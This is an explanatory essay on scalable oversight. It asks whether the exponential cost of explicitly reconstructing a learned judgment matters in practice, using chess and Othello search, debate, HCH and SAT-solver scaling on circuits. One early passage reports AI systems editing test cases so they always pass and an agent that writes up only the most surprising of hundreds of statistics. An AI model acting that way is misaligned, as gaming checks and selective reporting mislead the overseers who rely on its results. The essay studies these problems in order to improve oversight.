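# Does the exponential cost of spelling out a judgment matter in practice, or only in the worst case?

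## The argument from exponential cost, and what a worst-case bound says

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. Many of its methods split a hard judgment into small steps and have a person, or a weaker system that people trust, check the steps. These methods may require too many steps. A trained neural network or a practised person can reach a verdict in one pass without stating reasons (*learned evaluation*). An *explicit reconstruction* is a set of steps that together establish the same verdict, each of which the overseer can check. The number of steps in it may multiply by a constant factor with every added level of depth. If this exponential growth occurs for the judgments overseers care about, they cannot check those judgments this way, but the theorems behind this worry prove less than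 they seem to.

Chess is the clearest example. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given a position, it returns in one pass a preferred move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Each pass takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations by their count. Playing its preferred move every time, with no look-ahead outside the network, it reached an Elo rating of 2374 in a tournament of chess programs (the scale runs from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest humans). It also solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. Such ratings depend heavily on the opposition. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that a similar network from Google DeepMind rates 2895 against people in online blitz but 2299 against other programs, and for this reason they prefer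 the term "master" to "grandmaster".

Suppose someone asks why a chess position is good for White and wants the answer as look-ahead, listing the moves White can make, Black's possible replies, and so on. With b legal moves at each turn and a depth of d turns, counting each side's move as a turn, the full answer has b^d lines. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves at roughly 30. At that average, there are about 590 trillion lines at a depth of ten turns and about 3.5 × 10^29 at twenty, where most lines still stop well short of checkmate.

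### Why overseers want the steps

Nobody strictly needs an explanation of a chess judgment, because anyone can play the game out and see who wins. Other judgments can't be checked this way. The research organisation Ought (2022) gave two reasons for supervising how a system reaches its answer instead of supervising the outcome. For multi-decade forecasts or public policy, outcome data are somewhere between expensive and impossible to get. And a system trained on a measure of outcomes has an incentive to game the measure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already do this in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, where they often edit the test cases so that they always pass. It also describes an AI agent that carries out a social science project, computes hundreds of statistics on subgroups, and then writes up the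 most surprising one. The finished paper can look fine, so only someone who follows the steps would object.

Ought acknowledges that computer vision and language processing both began with structured, human-readable systems, and that end-to-end training beat them badly. This gives some reason to suspect that learned evaluation contains things that decompositions miss or could include only with great effort.

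The general method of decomposition is called factored cognition. It breaks a piece of reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks for workers who never see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies in the same way. After three rounds of delegation, the million workers at the bottom spend 250,000 hours in total, about 125 working years.

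The limiting case is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which Paul Christiano defined in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The process finishes only if each copy passes on easier questions than the one it received. With no limit on size, HCH could play perfect chess. Each copy would take one position, ask about every position one move further on, and report the best result. This is the b^d tree again, with a person at every node. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked what a modest version could do, with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person. That version would take 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that it could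 do something like get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

Another commenter noticed that such a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Memoization avoids this by storing each answer for reuse. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes memoization but treats it as out of scope, since it does not change what a tree of people could achieve in principle. It can still reduce the work enormously, and b^d counts every repetition as new work. Nor does anyone propose to run the whole tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that combines solutions to easy subproblems into a training signal for harder ones. The model learns to do in one step what a layer of the tree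 would have done, which saves work by reintroducing learned evaluation.

Debate is another way to avoid spelling out the whole tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The full reason for the right answer may be an exponentially large tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by two opponents who are each trying to win. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a strong player's move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Irving et al. hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical question. With perfect players and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the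 class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. That result allows the honest side to do an exponential amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, though recursive versions still have difficulty with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments in which neither side can find the fault.

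### Kinds of bound

Complexity theory describes cost as a function of the size n of the input. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). School multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The fastest method Aaronson could cite at the time for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, took about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

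A worst-case bound describes the slowest input of each size, even if only one input in a trillion is that slow. Average-case analysis estimates the running time on inputs drawn from a chosen probability distribution, so the result is only as relevant as the distribution. Smoothed analysis lies between the two. An adversary picks an input, random noise changes it slightly, and the bound covers the longest average running time the adversary can force. This explains why the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan under linear constraints, usually runs fast in practice. Some versions of the method take exponentially many steps on contrived inputs, but a little noise makes those inputs easy.

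Another kind of analysis measures the number of steps using both the input's size, n, and a second number, k, that describes some other feature of the input. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in f(k)·n^c steps, where c is a constant and f can be any function, however fast it grows. For example, a host with a list of 1,000 guests, including 2,000 pairs who refuse to meet, might ask whether dropping ten guests could leave no such pair. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten guests. But at least one guest from each pair has to go, so a search can pick any pair, try dropping each of the two, and repeat this with a remaining pair in each case. The search stops after ten drops, so it has at most 2^10 = 1,024 endings and takes a few million steps. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of guests to drop, k, but only mildly with the length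 of the list, so the method would be impractical if k were 100.

### When a hardness theorem reaches a judgment

A worst-case theorem bears on a particular judgment only if the inputs that come up in practice belong to the hard family and are large enough for the growth rate to matter. The overseer must also need an exact answer, and the method must not draw on earlier computation.

Chess meets none of these conditions. The theorem that chess takes exponential time concerns boards of n by n squares, with positions that mathematicians built for the proof. Real boards are eight by eight, and real games do not produce those positions. Players also need good moves but not perfect ones. Finally, Ruoss and colleagues relied on earlier computation. They trained their network on 15.3 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, and producing those took the equivalent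 of about 8,864 days on one processor. The network's single pass needs so little computation partly because Stockfish had already done the search. Even so, their best network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. The tree for an ordinary board may still be large, but its size has to be found by counting, because the theorem does not give it.

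It would be a mistake to dismiss hardness results on these grounds. Aaronson considers the complaint that complexity theory deals only with worst cases and infinite limits, and replies that the worst-case part has become much less accurate since the 1980s. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard for typical inputs, and researchers have studied such problems closely. For one of them, the discrete logarithm, random inputs are provably as hard as the hardest ones. More broadly, he argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion of the best available theory must explain why it fails in the case at hand. A missing condition is such an explanation. It means the theorem no longer supports the claim that a judgment takes a lot of computation, but the judgment still might.

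Knowing only whether a method takes polynomial or exponential time doesn't tell you much about whether it is practical. For every whole number n from 2 to 996, n^100 is larger than 2^n. At n = 30, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds, while one that takes n^100 steps needs a 148-digit number of them. By the time the exponential overtakes the polynomial, both step counts have about 300 digits and neither method is usable. Aaronson compares n^10000 with 1.00000001^n, which has only reached 2.7 when n is a hundred million. He adds that such cases are rare in practice, and that the polynomial methods people find have mostly turned out to be usable. That is a reasonable default for algorithms people designed, but it is less clear that it applies to explanations of what a trained network does, which nobody designed to be short.

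### Arithmetic steps and reasons

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a companion post to *Doubly-Efficient Debate*, argues that steps a person can check must always exist, with only polynomial overhead. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a simple model computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so a human version of the AI's computation exists and is only polynomially longer.

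The post also acknowledges that the polynomial may be far too large. Even if the slowdown only squares the number of steps, the chess network's 7.6 billion operations become about 5.8 × 10^19, which would take all eight billion people about 230 years to check at one step a second each, without sleeping. The post's own example is a language model that has learned fast shortcuts from its training data. A version of each shortcut that people could judge might have to be as long as the entire training set.

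The argument's second weakness matters more here. It guarantees only that a judgment can be spelled out in steps, and a network already comes with those. A forward pass of a language model with N parameters is an explicit list of roughly 2N arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The list therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not exponentially. For 100 billion parameters, it contains about 200 billion operations per token. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check any one of them, and a computer can repeat them all in well under a second.

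The written-out arithmetic also contains no reasons for the verdict. A typical line multiplies 0.031 by −1.7 and adds the result to a running total. Someone who checked all 7.6 billion operations of the chess network, at one a second for 241 years, would confirm only that these weights give this position, say, a 62% chance of a win for White. They would be no closer to knowing whether White really stands better. So the worry about exponential cost has to be about *translation*, which means turning the verdict into steps that mean something to the overseer and bear on whether it is right.

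How long such a translation would have to be is an empirical question. Monroe and colleagues found components in one of their chess networks that respond to forks, pins and other ideas from chess manuals, and could trace them to particular squares. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that a network of this family internally represents good moves some way ahead. If units like these accounted for most of a verdict, its translation might be fairly short, but it is far from clear that they do. Monroe and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and Miłosz and colleagues relay a result from a smaller relative of their network: on some puzzles the middle layers favour the winning move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. A faithful translation of that pass would give good reasons for the winning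 move, even though the network did not choose it.

### Finding, writing out and checking

Even when the steps are meaningful, "the cost of an explicit reconstruction" covers finding the steps, writing them out and checking them, which can take very different amounts of work. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take years, but the factors are a *certificate* that takes one line to write down and one multiplication to check. Mathematics has many such cases, and a famous one is Ramanujan's formulas, which other people proved without using his route to them. Aaronson describes the general pattern, which Kurt Gödel had seen in 1956. Finding a proof n symbols long by brute force means going through about 2^n strings, but the time to check a finished proof grows only polynomially with its length.

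In an example from Irving and colleagues, debate makes an argument quick to write and check, but finding the answer still takes exponential time. The question is how many primes there are below 2^n. A proof that lists every number has 2^n lines. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after n rounds a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 50, the range holds about 1.1 quadrillion numbers, but the judge does only fifty additions and one test. However, Alice must already know the counts, and Bob must know which half is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is some 34 million at n = 50 and about 10^30 at n = 200.

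The time a single check takes also varies. A computer can verify a line of formal proof in a tiny fraction of a second, so even a proof of a billion lines may be acceptable. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one instruction is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. Someone has to read each study to decide that. At an hour each, a thousand studies would take half a working year, even without exponential growth in the number of checks.

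## Chess and Othello: how much pruning saves

Finding the value of a chess position requires searching at most the b^d lines of a full look-ahead. A program can skip the lines that cannot affect the value, and programmers have known since 1958 that many such lines exist. Skipping them can save an enormous amount of work, but only if the program already has a good idea of which moves are best. Even then, the work still grows exponentially with depth.

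### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Game programs find the value of a position by *minimax*. They score the positions at the end of the look-ahead, here from White's point of view, and work backwards, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, uses a tree with two moves at each turn and a depth of three turns. White plays A or B, Black replies, White moves again, and the game reaches one of eight positions:

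| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can then reach | Best for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

After A, Black's best reply is A1, which limits White to 5. After B, Black replies B2 and limits White to 3. White should therefore play A, and the position is worth 5.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same value from fewer scores. During the search, the program keeps a record of the score White can already be sure of (alpha) and the score to which Black can already hold White (beta). Working down the table, it does the following:

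1. It reads 5 and 4, so A1 gives White 5. Black can now hold White to 5 after A.
2. It reads the 6 under A2. White would get at least 6 there, so Black will not choose A2, and the program skips the last score in that row, whatever it is. A is worth 5.
3. It reads 9 and 7 under B1, then 3 and 2 under B2. B is worth 3, which is less than 5, so A is the better move.

The program has read seven of the eight scores. If it had looked at B2 before B1, it would have read only five. B2's scores are 3 and 2, so Black can hold White to 3 after B. White can already get 5 from A, so the program could have skipped B1. If it had started with B and then looked at A2 before A1, it would have read all eight. The answer is 5 in every order.

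### The best case

Five is the minimum for this tree. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that with b moves at each turn and a depth of d turns, even a search in perfect order must read

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The two powers correspond to two things the search has to prove. To show that White can get at least 5, it's enough to give one good move at each of White's turns, but the proof must cover every Black reply. That takes b^⌊d/2⌋ end positions, which are the 5 and the 6 in the example. To show that White can't get more than 5, the proof must cover every White move and give one good reply to each, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉ (the 5, 4, 3 and 2). The 5 belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts one.

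Marsland gives an average of about 35 moves per turn for chess. At a depth of eight turns, the full tree has about 2.25 trillion end positions, and the minimum with perfect pruning is 3,001,249, some 750,000 times fewer. At sixteen turns, the minimum is about 4.5 trillion, twice the size of the unpruned tree at eight, so perfect pruning doubles the depth a program can reach with a given amount of work. The pruned tree still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 5.9 per turn (the square root of 35) instead of 35. At forty turns, or twenty moves by each side, the minimum is about 1.5 × 10^31.

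### Trying good moves first

The best move in a position isn't known before the search, so a program has to use rules of thumb to decide which moves to try first. Marsland describes the usual methods. Programs try captures early, as well as moves that have just refuted a similar line. Most also search to a small depth first, then start each deeper search with the best move from the previous one.

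The search therefore relies on the evaluation it was supposed to replace, both to order moves and to score the positions where the look-ahead stops. Bad ordering only slows the search, but a bad score can make the answer wrong. Chess programs have to score nearly all of these positions by evaluation because the lines stop long before checkmate. In 1986 the evaluation was a hand-written formula based on piece counts and features such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish now uses a small neural network. An overseer who had all 3,001,249 lines of the minimal tree would therefore also have about three million scores that nobody has explained.

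Programs guess the move order very well. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. When one good move was enough to end the search of a position, the programs tried such a move first more than 90 to 95% of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where most of the positions are, this fell to about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. They also cite reports that four older chess programs searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many positions as the minimal tree contains.

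Programs save more work by recognising repeated positions. The same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, so programs memoize their results in a *transposition table*. Plaat and colleagues found that this made the minimal tree four times smaller for chess at a depth of nine turns and nine times smaller for checkers at fifteen. It helps less in Othello, where one move can change many squares. In chess and checkers, the saving was like having 10 to 20% fewer moves in each position. It compounds with depth, but the tree still grows exponentially.

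The true minimum search tree is smaller than the usual minimum. Several moves may refute the same line, and programs stop at the first one that works, even if another (a series of checks, say, with few legal replies) would need a much smaller tree. In shallow checkers searches without a transposition table, choosing the refutation with the smallest tree each time made the whole tree four to five times smaller, compared with 1.16 times for chess. But to find those refutations, the researchers had to search almost the whole unpruned tree, and once repeated positions count as well, the calculation becomes infeasible at any interesting depth. So a much shorter proof of a position's value may exist but take too much computation to find. Practical improvements are more modest. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *New Advances in Alpha-Beta Searching*, combined two of them and reduced the search by 35%, which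 is equivalent to less than a third of a turn of extra depth.

### Exact pruning and risky pruning

Current engines seem to do far better than the Knuth-Moore formula allows. The usual measure is the *effective branching factor*, which *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, defines as the number B for which B^depth equals the number of positions visited. In a single search from the starting position, Stockfish 17 visited 422,735,554 positions to reach a depth of 50, so B was about 1.49. At a depth of 30, B was about 1.68. The Chessprogramming wiki instead compares each round of deepening with the one before. By a rough version of that measure, Stockfish's total grew by only about 23% per turn between depths 30 and 50.

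No exact method could achieve this. With 35 moves per turn and perfect ordering, alpha-beta would need about 8 × 10^38 end positions at a depth of 50, and merging repeated positions would not reduce that number nearly enough. Stockfish reaches such depths by neglecting moves that look bad. One common technique is to search the first three or four moves in the ordering to full depth and many of the others less deeply. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, this alone can often bring the effective branching factor below 2. A "depth of 50" therefore describes the lines the program did not cut short, and a more selective program reaches the same depth with less work. Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49.

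Marsland warned in 1986 that dropping moves because they look unpromising was unreliable and had no theoretical basis. The practice has since become standard, and it evidently works well enough to win games. People also plan this way. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the best plan required accepting large losses early on. Participants looked ahead along several branches but cut off the ones that seemed unpromising. For an overseer, the difference in reliability between exact pruning and this kind matters more than the difference in speed. A value found by exact pruning is as reliable as the scores at the end of the lines, while a value found with a branching factor of 1.49 also depends on millions of unrecorded guesses about which moves were safe to ignore.

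### What search adds to a good evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that plays without search. Given a position and a legal move, the network predicts which of 128 bands the chance of winning falls into. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance. Making the network larger helped less and less. In a tournament among programs, they measured ratings of 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million.

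They also tested two other programs with and without search. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising or little-explored line, evaluates the position it reaches and averages the result back up the line. Leela Chess Zero's rating rose from 2418 with its evaluation network alone to 2858 with 400 such steps per move, and AlphaZero's rose from 1992 to 2470. Four hundred steps is tiny next to the three million end positions of the minimal tree at eight turns. Adding a little search to a good evaluation makes a program much stronger, but it doesn't make the evaluation itself any easier to spell out.

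A checkers game between the champion Marion Tinsley and Chinook, the program built by Jonathan Schaeffer's group, gives some idea of how much search it could take to spell out a judgment. Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and its evaluation showed an advantage, but it lost. In Schaeffer's account, quoted in Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022), Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen the win at move 11, straight after Chinook's mistake, and Chinook would have had to look 60 moves ahead to see it. Plaat and colleagues put the average number of moves available in a checkers position at about three. If a "move" in Schaeffer's account means one player's turn, the Knuth-Moore minimum is about 118,000 end positions at 20 moves and 410 trillion at 60. Tinsley surely didn't go through anywhere near that many. Schaeffer attributed this "sixth sense" to experience, and Tinsley had studied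 the game intensely. One anecdote is thin evidence, but in this case a practised judgment was right and a fairly deep explicit search was wrong.

### Othello solved, chess not

For some games, the judgment has been spelled out in full. *Weakly solving* a game means proving the result of perfect play from the starting position and giving a strategy that achieves it. A *strong* solution gives the result for every position that can arise. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

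Othello has about 10^28 positions, some 20 million times as many. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images as one, and ran a strong Othello program, Edax, on each for ten seconds. Takizawa used these assessments to pick 2,587 positions whose predicted results would prove the draw if all were correct. Takizawa then broke these down into 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares and searched those to the end of the game with a modified version of Edax. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

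Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Yet Edax searched only one in every 6.5 billion possible positions, far fewer than earlier research had predicted. The Knuth-Moore formula would have been a poor guide to how many positions Edax would search. With Takizawa's averages of ten moves per turn and 58 turns, it gives a minimum of 2 × 10^29 end positions. Real Othello trees are irregular and contain repeated positions, so the number searched had to be measured.

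Human experts had already predicted the draw that the enormous search confirmed. Much of the work also went into positions that Edax had assessed as clearly won or lost. Takizawa points out that a proof can't skip these positions. It therefore has to refute in full even the silly moves that a player can dismiss at a glance. Some of the lopsided positions took a very long time, possibly because Edax's evaluation makes systematic errors in positions that rarely come up in real games.

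This proof guarantees only that Takizawa's program won't lose. If the opponent blunders, the program may fail to take advantage. Takizawa proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) formally defines this as a category between weak and strong solutions.

Takizawa thinks chess might be the next such game to be solved, but that solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power. Common estimates put the number of legal chess positions at around 10^44. If a proof had to search the same share of them as in Othello, it would need ten quadrillion times as much work. Othello's endings are also manageable because every move fills a square, so a position with 36 empty squares is at most 36 placements from the end. A chess position can be much further from the end, because the pieces can keep moving around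 for a very long time.

### When deeper search makes play worse

Looking further ahead takes more computation, and in some games it also gives worse answers, which researchers call *lookahead pathology*. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, studied a game on a board whose squares are marked at random as wins for one player or the other. The players take turns cutting the board into b strips and discarding all but one, until the last square decides the winner. A natural way to evaluate a position for a player is the share of remaining squares marked as wins for that player.

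Nau simulated 3,200 games for each setting and checked how often a program chose a winning move over a losing one. With five strips and seven turns to go, it was right 59.4% of the time when it looked one turn ahead and 53.8% when it looked five ahead, which is close to chance. When it looked six ahead, near enough to the end of the game, it was always right. Nau also proved a theorem about why deeper search can do worse. Under certain conditions, if there are enough moves per turn, searching deeper makes it increasingly likely that every move receives the same top score, so the program has to choose at random.

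The pathology disappeared when Nau changed only how the board was filled, so that neighbouring positions had similar strength. In the same test, the program's success rate rose from 96.9% at one turn to 99.8% at five. This similarity probably explains much of why search works in chess and checkers, where a single move usually changes a position only a little. Early endings may also help. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse only with the function that detected wins solely at the bottom of the tree.

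Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions in real games too. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Neighbouring chess positions may also be less alike than this explanation suggests. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) used the chess engine Stockfish to assess tens of thousands of positions. In 40 to 50% of them, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move reversed which side stood better. In artificial games with the same property, Monte Carlo tree search often played worse the more it searched. An overseer who splits a judgment into more steps can likewise reach a less accurate verdict if the small judgments at the bottom are noisy and mostly unrelated to one another.

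### What the overseer gets

Takizawa published the programs and raw data for Othello, so anyone with enough computing power can check any of the 1.5 billion subproblems. A short script that looks up the results, and uses Edax once 36 squares are left, never loses. This is enough for an overseer who only needs to know that the verdict is right. But the data don't explain why Othello is a draw, beyond showing that every attempt to do better than a draw fails, each for its own reasons.

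If every reply to a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate within three turns, a club player can read the whole tree and understand why the sacrifice works. A small advantage that appears only after twenty turns has no such explanation, and the engine instead prints a *principal variation*, the best line it found for both sides. Asking for more than one line makes the engine weaker. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 15.1, given the same thinking time, lost 97 Elo points when it had to work out the two best moves with their lines, and 235 points for the best five. Those five lines still leave out most of the opponent's replies, so a player who wants to know what is wrong with an omitted reply has to run another search.

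## Circuits and ciphers: the same solver, opposite results

Chess programs search quickly because they guess well which moves to try first. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, a more general kind of search, avoid much of the work by recording why a guess failed. This often removes the exponential growth on formulas that describe computer circuits, but the same programs make almost no progress on formulas that describe ciphers.

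### Satisfiability and learned clauses

A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be true or false. Solvers usually take it as a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of a few conditions to hold, such as "A is false, or B is false, or C is true". The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Anyone can check a proposed choice by reading down the list, so a satisfying choice is a certificate. Finding one can be much harder, because n variables have 2^n combinations of values, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 variables.

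NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that SAT is in NP and a computer can rewrite any other NP problem as a SAT formula in polynomial time. A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time would therefore do the same for scheduling, factoring and thousands of other problems. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

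Nearly all modern solvers for industrial problems use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out everything that the clauses then force, and guesses again. When the forced values contradict each other, it traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula includes these rules:

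1. If A and B are true, C is true.
2. If B is true, D is true.
3. C and D are not both true.

The solver guesses that A is true, makes twenty guesses about unrelated variables, and then guesses that B is true. Rule 1 forces C to be true and rule 2 forces D to be true, which breaks rule 3. The solver learns the clause "A is false or B is false", goes back to the point where it guessed A, and concludes that B is false. A solver without learning would step back one guess at a time, and it could run into the same contradiction under each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of the unrelated guesses.

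Clause learning is a form of memoization. If the solver reaches a contradiction that depends on no guesses, the formula has no solution, and the list of learned clauses is a proof that a simple program can check line by line. This proof is an explicit reconstruction of the verdict "unsatisfiable", and it may be extremely long.

The famous pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. People can easily see that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation using only the kind of step that CDCL solvers take must grow exponentially with n, even if the solver guesses perfectly. Cook had already found refutations of polynomial length in a system that also allows proofs to define new variables. The length of an explicit reconstruction therefore depends on both the judgment and the steps the checker accepts.

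### Large easy formulas and small hard ones

CDCL solvers routinely solve real-world formulas with millions of variables, as Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) note in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*. Formulas crafted from mathematical puzzles are often much smaller, yet very hard for the same solvers. Random formulas are also hard. To get a usable set, the researchers had to go back to competitions from 2007 and 2009 and keep only the formulas their solver finished within five minutes.

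The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have structure that solvers exploit. Zulkoski and colleagues tested how much of the variation in solving time (on a logarithmic scale) several proposed measures of structure could account for, using about 7,000 formulas. On formulas from industrial applications, the numbers of variables and clauses and their ratio accounted for 3% of the variation. Models that used the popular structural measures treewidth and community structure reached 5% and 6%, respectively. The best combination of measures reached 29%, on the 420 formulas for which the researchers could compute all of them. Yet on nearly 5,000 formulas from a single bug-finding tool, size and ratio alone accounted for 84%.

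In a mixed collection, a larger formula is usually a different problem. The study therefore couldn't show how solving time grows as a single problem gets bigger, which is what a claim of exponential growth describes.

### How solving time grows on 766 circuits

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this growth directly in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. They used *bounded model checking*, in which engineers ask whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state for the first time at step K. The formula contains one copy of the circuit's rules for each step. Values that satisfy the formula describe a way for the circuit to fail, and an unsatisfiable formula means it can't fail for the first time at step K.

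The researchers took 766 circuits from a hardware-checking competition and generated 76,600 formulas, one for each circuit at every K from 1 to 100. For each circuit, they ran CaDiCaL, a widely used CDCL solver, on larger and larger formulas until it found a failure or exceeded the time limit. They then checked whether a linear, polynomial or exponential curve best fitted the solving times. They repeated the study with an older type of solver that guesses and backtracks but doesn't learn clauses.

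| Growth of solving time with formula size | Families, with clause learning | Families, without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

With clause learning, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the formula in about a fifth of the families and linearly in 43% of them. Nothing obvious in the formulas distinguishes the two groups. They come from the same competition, and the same program generated them. For one circuit, solving time even grows exponentially over odd numbers of steps and linearly over even ones.

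These shares depend on how the researchers ran CaDiCaL. They turned off the routines that simplify a formula before and during the search, so that the times would reflect clause learning alone. They also turned off the deletion of old learned clauses, although turning it back on left the labels of 730 families unchanged. They solved every formula from scratch, while engineers can carry learned clauses over from one K to the next. A solver with all its usual features might do better on some of the 148 exponential families.

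The labels are also only curve fits, some based on as few as five solving times. The linear curve received a small bonus so that the more flexible polynomial would not be chosen just for fitting noise. A family with exponential growth up to step 40 might level off later, and a linear one might not stay linear. The competition's collection is also not a random sample of the circuits that companies check.

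### The measures that failed

The *clause-variable ratio*, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, helps indicate how hard a random formula is to solve. Random formulas with three conditions per clause are hardest at a ratio of around 4.3, where they go from mostly having solutions to mostly having none. But Zhang and colleagues found similar ratios in all their circuit formulas, whether solving time grew linearly or exponentially.

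*Community structure* describes how well the variables divide into groups, with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The linear and exponential families both scored highly on it, so a high score doesn't explain the difference between them. It had seemed a promising explanation because industrial formulas score highly and random ones don't.

*Treewidth* measures how far the network of connections between variables is from a tree. If it is small, a method can work through the formula piece by piece and store a table of results at each boundary. This takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, like the guest-list problem. A circuit unrolled over many steps is a chain in which each step connects only to its neighbours, so its treewidth stays roughly the same as the chain gets longer. The piece-by-piece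 method would scale linearly on all 766 families, and CDCL does not, so treewidth can't explain the difference.

This also means that the exponential growth in the 148 families comes from using CDCL on those circuits. Another method would avoid it but might need impractically large tables. For a circuit with 100 bits of memory, the table at each boundary could need 2^100 entries.

### Proofdoors

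The *proofdoor*, from a companion theory paper by Sunidhi Singh and colleagues, separates the two groups much better. The idea is to cut the formula into consecutive parts and find a summary, which logicians call an interpolant, at each cut. A summary follows from the parts before the cut, uses only variables that appear on both sides, and is enough to contradict the parts after it. Each summary must also follow from the previous summary and the part between them, so a solver that has a summary no longer needs anything before it.

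Take a circuit that stores a number in eight bits, starting at 0. At each step, an outside signal determines whether the circuit adds 2 or 4, wrapping round when the number gets too large. The forbidden state is 7. Over 100 steps, there are 2^100 possible sequences of signals, or about 1.3 × 10^30. But the last bit starts at 0 and stays 0 after every step, and the last bit of 7 is 1. The summary "the last bit is 0", repeated at each cut, proves that the circuit is safe.

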